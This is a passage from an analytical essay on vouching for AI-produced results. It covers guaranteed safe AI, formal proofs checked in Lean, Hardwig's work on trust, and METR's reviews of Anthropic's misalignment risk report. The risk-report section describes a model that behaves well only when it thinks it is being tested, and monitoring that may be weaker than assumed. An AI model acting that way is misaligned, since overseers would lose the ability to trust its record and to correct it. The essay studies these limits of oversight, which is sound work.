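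Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from level 0, where there is none, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and no model is necessary. The levels in between include simulators that nobody can interpret and causal models that experts have audited. Specifications run from level 0 to level 7, a complete account of everything people might want in every situation. The hospital's rule about years of life would be around level 3, a handwritten specification of a limited property. They acknowledge that broader terms are hard to define. People disagree, for example, about borderline cases of "harm". Requiring a chatbot never to give advice that it *believes* is harmful would remove the need to predict the advice's effects, but it would require a reliable way to read the model's beliefs.

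The world model may also be wrong, and the guarantee has to allow for this. If the probability of an error is at most ε at each step, a plan that meets its specification in the model for n steps will do so in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 1 in 1,000, this is about 98 per cent for 24 steps but 37 per cent for 1,000. Guarantees for short periods are therefore much stronger. At the end of each period, a system could shut down or switch to a safe mode unless someone verifies it again.

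Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. James Fetzer made the same argument about programs. Dickson's example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal methods to show that its software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the lander would land safely. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80 per cent of that risk.

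Dickson also thinks that the worst dangers from AI are too complicated to model. He argues that researchers would have to simulate a human body for years to determine whether a new virus is harmful. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also need detailed measurements of a body to start the simulation. Mapping one millionth of a human brain took scientists at Google several years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

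Ammann's *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* replies that a model can be accurate without being precise. A model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which is enough if the equipment is safe at any temperature below that. For a virus, she suggests checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. If none can, the virus cannot infect anyone, so there is no need to simulate a whole body. The check is cautious, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies. Monitoring could catch remaining errors by comparing the model's predictions with what happens, and hand control to a simpler backup system when they differ.

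Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the proposal originated, doubts that anyone can build models both cautious enough to be right and precise enough to be useful. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said that biological proposals like these were far beyond current science. In a comment on Ammann's essay, he wrote that the whole programme is "vaporware" until someone demonstrates it.

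The hospital case illustrates his doubt about cautious models. Suppose the model predicts only that the bed would add between 15 and 45 points to Ruth's chance of survival, and between 5 and 35 to Daniel's. These ranges are more likely to be right than single numbers. But Ruth's expected gain is now between 1.5 and 4.5 years and Daniel's between 2 and 14, so the model no longer supports a recommendation. Engineers can use a cautious temperature prediction by leaving a margin, but the hospital can't do the same because one patient must go without the bed.

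Ammann thinks the method suits systems that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She thinks it is less suited to chatbots or to problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Her reason also seems to apply to Ruth and Daniel, because averages over many patients do not determine what will happen to either of them.

A narrower specification can sometimes avoid the difficulty. Steve Omohundro, another of the proposal's co-authors, suggests in a comment on Ammann's essay that a DNA synthesis machine should make only sequences on a safety board's approved list. Engineers would need no theory of disease to prove that the machine obeys the list. The board would still have to decide what is safe, but without a deadline. Similarly, the hospital could prove that a patient's insurance never affects the recommendation, if no other information reveals it. This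 would rule out one kind of unfairness without settling who should get the bed.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue, more ambitiously, that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to make it safe. This inference seems hasty, because a system might predict the world well by means that nobody can inspect, leaving people without a world model they could audit. Their stronger reply is that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and an explicit model at least lets people see and challenge those assumptions.

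The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the main attempt to put these ideas into practice, led first by David Dalrymple and now by Nora Ammann. The programme began in 2024 to show that AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that Dalrymple cancelled the plan to develop specialised AI for this purpose because general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. The programme moved £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. By May 2026, Ammann also thought it less likely that countries would agree in time to put verified gatekeepers between powerful AI systems and the world.

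The programme's first priority is now cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. He preferred software partly because results come sooner, but the change also fits the critics' view that formal methods work best in closed, well-understood domains. Dickson had expected AI not to help enough with formal verification until it was too late. The 123 libraries suggest he was too pessimistic about software, but his objection to proofs about bodies and societies still stands.

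### Judging without a checker

When no proof is available, a doctor might ask a second AI model whether the first one's recommendation is sensible. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives some reason for caution. It tested whether AI models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The researchers' opinions served as the standard because nobody can prove that one proposal is better than another.

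Claude wrote the proposals, and four researchers scored each group of them from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread a proposal. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. Baig and colleagues kept opinions that the researchers held with strong confidence after discussion, and pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, and they estimated that another researcher would agree with the label 77 per cent of the time.

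The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60 per cent of the labels, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Baig and colleagues found that the other models were not clearly better than chance, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. The test had only 92 pairs, so it cannot reliably rank the models. But AI systems were solving famous mathematical problems in the same months, so progress on tasks with a checker evidently does not guarantee progress on tasks without one.

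The test may underestimate both the researchers and the model. According to a reader's comment on *TASTE*, the researchers seem to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and the model had little time to think and no access to the web. Fable 5 also did better, scoring 69 per cent, on pairs of proposals that addressed different research questions. Because the labels are opinions, a model that disagrees with one may occasionally be right. Medicine has an advantage because doctors eventually learn which patients survived, while a rejected research proposal usually has no outcome.

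Where people still have to judge the results themselves, they soon run out of time. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) told groups of AI agents to make useful progress in several scientific fields, without giving them any ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced so many notes, papers and proofs that the two researchers estimated a full review would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they checked, and a proof assistant had verified several of the results. The agents also proposed laboratory experiments, which someone will have to run.

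## What does a person who vouches for an unsurveyed result answer for?

Scientists put their names to work they had not checked themselves long before AI agents wrote papers faster than anyone could review them. In 1983 a physics paper of three and a half pages had 99 authors. The philosopher John Hardwig asked one of them, William Bugg, how they had done the experiment, and reported what he learned in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). The team spent about 50 person-years on the equipment and another 50 collecting data. Five groups in different places then went through more than two million pictures, measured 300,000 events and found 47 that involved the short-lived particles they were looking for. A few people drafted the paper, and many of the other authors would not have known where a given number in it came from.

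### Evidence that no one person has

Hardwig reduced such cases to a simple pattern. Ann knows one fact and Ben knows another. Carl takes Ann's word for her fact and draws a conclusion from it. Dora takes Ben's word for his fact and Carl's word for his conclusion, and infers the final result. Eve hears the result from Dora. None of the five has all the evidence, so does anyone know that the result is true?

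Hardwig thought that somebody must know the result, since otherwise much of modern science would not be knowledge. He offered two accounts and let readers choose. In the first, Dora and Eve know the result "vicariously", without having the evidence for it. In the second, only the group knows it, so Dora may say "we know" but not "I know". In either case, they depend on one another's competence and honesty. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig added that an expert must also be conscientious and a good judge of the limits of their expertise.

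The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits this pattern fairly well. Some people had studied Mathlib's formal statement, others had compiled the files, and others understood the kernels. But Hardwig also held that a chain of trust must end with people who have the evidence. In the physics experiment, somebody had handled each piece of evidence, whereas nobody has followed most of the steps in the Riemann proof. Its chain ends with a machine, which is acceptable if Tyler Burge was right that people may rely on a computer's reasoning.

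Critics have mostly objected to another of Hardwig's claims. He held that an expert's word gives a listener a good reason to believe something but is not evidence that it is true. He argued that the case for a claim gets no stronger when one more person learns that an expert has evidence for it. Moretti, in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*, replies with a theorem about probability. Roughly, if the expert's word makes it more likely that the expert has good evidence, and such evidence makes the claim more likely, then the expert's word makes the claim more likely, unless it counts against the claim in some other way. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, also rejects the claim but thinks Hardwig's account of how experts depend on one another holds without it.

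A small calculation supports the critics. Suppose that half of all proofs of a certain kind are correct, and that a referee approves 95 per cent of the correct ones and 10 per cent of the faulty ones. If the referee approves a proof, the probability that it is correct rises from 50 per cent to

0.475 / (0.475 + 0.05),

or about 90 per cent. For anyone who hears of the approval, that is surely evidence.

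Hardwig was right about a related point, though. If ten people repeat the referee's verdict without reading the proof, the probability that it is correct stays at 90 per cent. If a second referee with the same record checks the proof independently and approves it, the probability rises to about 99 per cent. The dozens of people who compiled Levent Alpöge's files each added some evidence, because any of those runs could have failed, but people who read that the proof was correct and passed the news on added none.

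### What people have promised

People who vouch for a result they have not surveyed usually choose their words carefully. When *Discrete & Computational Geometry* published the full proof of the Kepler conjecture in 2006, its editors wrote in a foreword, quoted by Thomas Hales and colleagues, that the review had left the referees with "a strong degree of conviction of the essential correctness of the proof approach". The editors added that the referees had tested specific assertions in detail and found them essentially correct every time. These statements cover only the approach and the tested assertions, so they are consistent with the hundreds of small errors that Hales's team later corrected, and even with the gap in the main estimate.

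The referees had a recent reason for caution. As the National Academies recount, Wu-Yi Hsiang of the University of California, Berkeley, published a 100-page proof of the same conjecture in a mathematics journal in 1993. Mathematicians soon found errors in it, and most did not accept it, though Hsiang stood by it. Hsiang and the journal had both publicly vouched for the proof, but neither endorsement was a good enough reason to believe it.

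Hales and Samuel Ferguson had more to answer for than the referees. They took responsibility for errors in the text and code of their original proof, and they could not limit this to the parts someone had tested. In practice, this meant repairing errors rather than promising that there were none. Hales and his colleagues published a list of mistakes with page numbers and corrections, noted that it also applies to the shorter version in the *Annals of Mathematics*, and asked readers to send further errors to Hales. Mathematicians who had relied on the proof could use the list to see whether a correction affected them.

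Kevin Buzzard, by contrast, told Anthropic that he could make no claims about its formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem until he could see it compile. His own computer could not compile it, so Anthropic lent him a larger machine. He was declining to vouch for the code, not the theorem, which mathematicians had accepted since the 1990s.

He was equally careful about the hundreds of mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. He wrote on Xena that people had not yet answered all four of his questions about Lean proofs for many of the papers, though he had no reason to believe that any would fail. He had no concrete reason to suspect a mistake, which is J. L. Austin's test, but he still did not vouch for the papers, because nobody had done the checks. Caution was sensible, since a sign error had already led OpenAI to retract three of the papers that came without Lean code.

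The Lean and Mathlib communities went furthest, certifying that both the statement and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis were correct. They listed their grounds under Buzzard's four questions, so that if the certificate was wrong, readers could identify which ground had failed. Some of the grounds are qualified. For example, the communities wrote that the checkers con-leche and con-ron cannot accept a false proof "relative to set theory", which leaves open the remote possibility that set theory is inconsistent. They did not claim to understand the proof, and said they looked forward to work that would explain its ideas.

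They wrote "We have full confidence", and the byline on their statement names the two communities instead of any person. This fits Hardwig's second account, in which a group can know something that none of its members knows alone. It is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know who will answer for a mistake. Mathlib's maintainers would presumably correct a faulty definition, and a checker's developers would fix a bug, but no individual has promised that the theorem is true.

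### Does someone have to understand the system?

Philosophers have studied a similar problem with weapons and vehicles that act without direct human control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for keeping such systems under human control. Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the reasons that matter to the people concerned. Their tracing condition requires that among the people who design or use the system, at least one

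- understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects its use may have, and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

The idea comes from work on responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but people can still trace the crash to the decision to drink before driving. Similarly, someone who cannot follow a machine's reasoning may have decided earlier to rely on the machine, and they answer for that decision.

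Proofs offer the best case that someone could meet the tracing condition by understanding the checker and not the result. The condition concerns what a system can do and what effects it may have, not how it works inside. Someone who has read the formal statement and knows how a kernel works understands that the kernel should reject a faulty proof, however Claude found it. They can also foresee the main effects of accepting the proof, such as mathematicians no longer having to assume the hypothesis in other theorems. They would learn little more about either by reading the proof's 17 million lines.

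The answer is less clear when the checker covers only part of what can go wrong. Suppose an AI model chooses drugs and doses for a hospital's patients, and a short program blocks any dose above the published maximum. The pharmacist understands this program completely but does not know how the model makes its choices. If a patient receives a dose above the maximum, people can fairly ask the pharmacist why the program let it through. If the model prescribes the wrong drug at a permitted dose, understanding the program does not help the pharmacist answer for the error, because the program checks only doses.

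A defender could reply that the pharmacist knows the model may choose the wrong drug, and is responsible for using it anyway. That seems right, but knowing that a mistake is possible is very different from knowing how often it happens, or with which patients. If knowing it is possible were enough, anyone who had read a general warning about AI could meet the condition, and it would exclude almost nothing. Someone who understands only a checker can therefore answer for the errors it can catch, but needs other grounds, such as tests of the model on past patients, to answer for the rest.

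The phrase "in a position to understand" is hard to apply even to proofs. Lean's developers were in as good a position as anyone to understand their kernel, and they missed the bug that let it accept the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The condition cannot sensibly require people to foresee every fault, and Austin did not require this of people who say "I know".

The tracing condition also conflicts with Hardwig's view that a group can know something even when each member understands only a part. The condition requires at least one person who understands both the system's effects and their own responsibility, so a large collaboration can know a great deal and still fail it. A group could meet it by appointing someone to learn enough about each part to answer for the whole. That person would have to know what each colleague had checked and what nobody had, but would not have to redo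 everyone's work.

### Trusting a process because of its record

Many opaque systems have no checker, but people still trust some of them because they usually work. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended this kind of trust for computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). A simulation can involve so many steps that no person could examine everything relevant to the result. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that someone can still be justified in believing the result if it came from a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time.

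Evidence that a process is reliable can come from four sources. Programmers can test whether the code does what they intended and whether its results match measurements. Researchers can check whether different models agree. People can look at how well similar methods have worked before, including their failures. Experts can judge whether the methods and results make sense. For example, few people could follow the calculations behind a weather forecast, but meteorologists compare forecasts with the weather every day.

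This approach fits well with Hardwig's account of trust. *Believing on Trust* (Kappel, 2014) suggests that people can gain knowledge by believing what others say if their trust is selective and they withdraw it when there are signs of trouble. On this view, listeners don't need to construct an argument for the speaker's reliability each time, but they must be the kind of listener who would notice a bad source.

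A record of past success also has a precise limit. Suppose a system has handled 1,000 cases without a mistake. If its true error rate were 0.3 per cent, the probability of such a run would be

(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰,

or about 5 per cent. So the record is good evidence that the error rate is below roughly 3 in 1,000, but it cannot show that the rate is one in a million. Even the weaker conclusion assumes that the next case is like the earlier ones. A forecaster with a fine record in Norway may do badly in the tropics.

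The assumption fails completely if somebody is looking for cases that the system gets wrong. By July 2026, Lean's kernel had checked an enormous number of proofs and had an excellent reputation. But that record came mostly from people trying to prove true theorems, so it contained little evidence about how the kernel would handle a proof built around one of its bugs. The soundness bound of the sum-check protocol does not have this weakness because it holds for every possible prover.

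Deciding what counts as "the same process" is also difficult. Philosophers call this the generality problem. "Lean's kernel", "Lean's kernel checking AI-generated proofs" and "Lean's kernel checking proofs designed to deceive it" all describe the same program, but its error rate may be very different under each description. Someone who vouches for a result based on a process's track record therefore has to say which cases the record includes.

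Durán and Formanek could point out that past success is only one of their four sources. Tests can include hostile cases, and after July Lean's developers had such evidence, because Daniel Selsam had used an AI system to search the kernel for bugs. Such tests improve the evidence considerably, but they cover only the attacks that the testers thought of or their tools could find, unless someone also proves a theorem about all possible attacks, as Joachim Breitner did for con-leche.

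### Vouching when there is no kernel to run

Companies that build advanced AI have to judge whether their models are safe without anything like a kernel. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The argument has eight main claims, two of which rest on further claims. Anthropic argues, for instance, that severe, widespread and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely", and that some kinds of catastrophic harm are "likely to be mitigated". These phrases express judgement rather than calculated error probabilities, and nobody can combine them the way a verifier combines the rounds of a protocol.

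One supporting claim relies on the record of earlier Anthropic models, which suggests such misalignment is unlikely in the new ones. Anthropic gives two reasons this inference could fail. Abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger, and models might recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is testing it would build up a spotless record. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which covers Claude models. Claude also wrote con-leche, but a kernel could check the accompanying proof, whereas nothing comparable can check Claude's opinion of a risk assessment.

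METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

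These judgements are compatible. An engineer might agree that a footbridge is safe today because few people cross it at a time, but find that the owner's inspection report could not show whether it would hold a crowd. Someone who remembers only that the engineer called the bridge safe may take a crowd across it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, included both judgements in a section heading, writing that METR questioned the methodology but "Affirms Risk is Low". Even that wording is stronger than a best guess, and METR cannot control how others repeat its conclusions.

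Jurkovic and colleagues at METR disclosed that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments, none of which altered a conclusion. METR did not examine the models itself for this review, so it answered only for reading the report carefully and judging it honestly.

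In November METR published two assessments based on much more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Anthropic also let METR disclose these redactions, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

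More access gave METR better grounds for its beliefs, but readers had to take more on trust. Anyone who doubts the Lean communities can download the exported proof and run a checker, whereas readers who doubt METR's November conclusions cannot see most of the evidence behind them. Another expert with the same access might also read that evidence differently.

That makes METR's independence important. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written a month before the October review, argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away, and that it is too close to the company. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that accountants with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from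 an audit.

Hardwig would have considered this kind of objection fair. He thought laypeople should usually defer to experts, but could reasonably refuse if an expert had an interest in the outcome or was protecting colleagues. He also noted that such objections matter less among experts, who can test one another's arguments directly. They also matter less for results that a kernel can check. Some of the people who checked the Riemann proof used a tool made by Anthropic, where Alpöge works, but this mattered little because anyone could repeat the checks.

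METR judged the risk report harshly even though Anthropic could have vetoed that judgement, which is some evidence that these ties did not decide METR's conclusions. It does not resolve the complaints about staff and authority. A correct proof stays correct, but METR's October verdict was about the models of July and was based mainly on what those models could not yet do, so a more capable model would need a new review.
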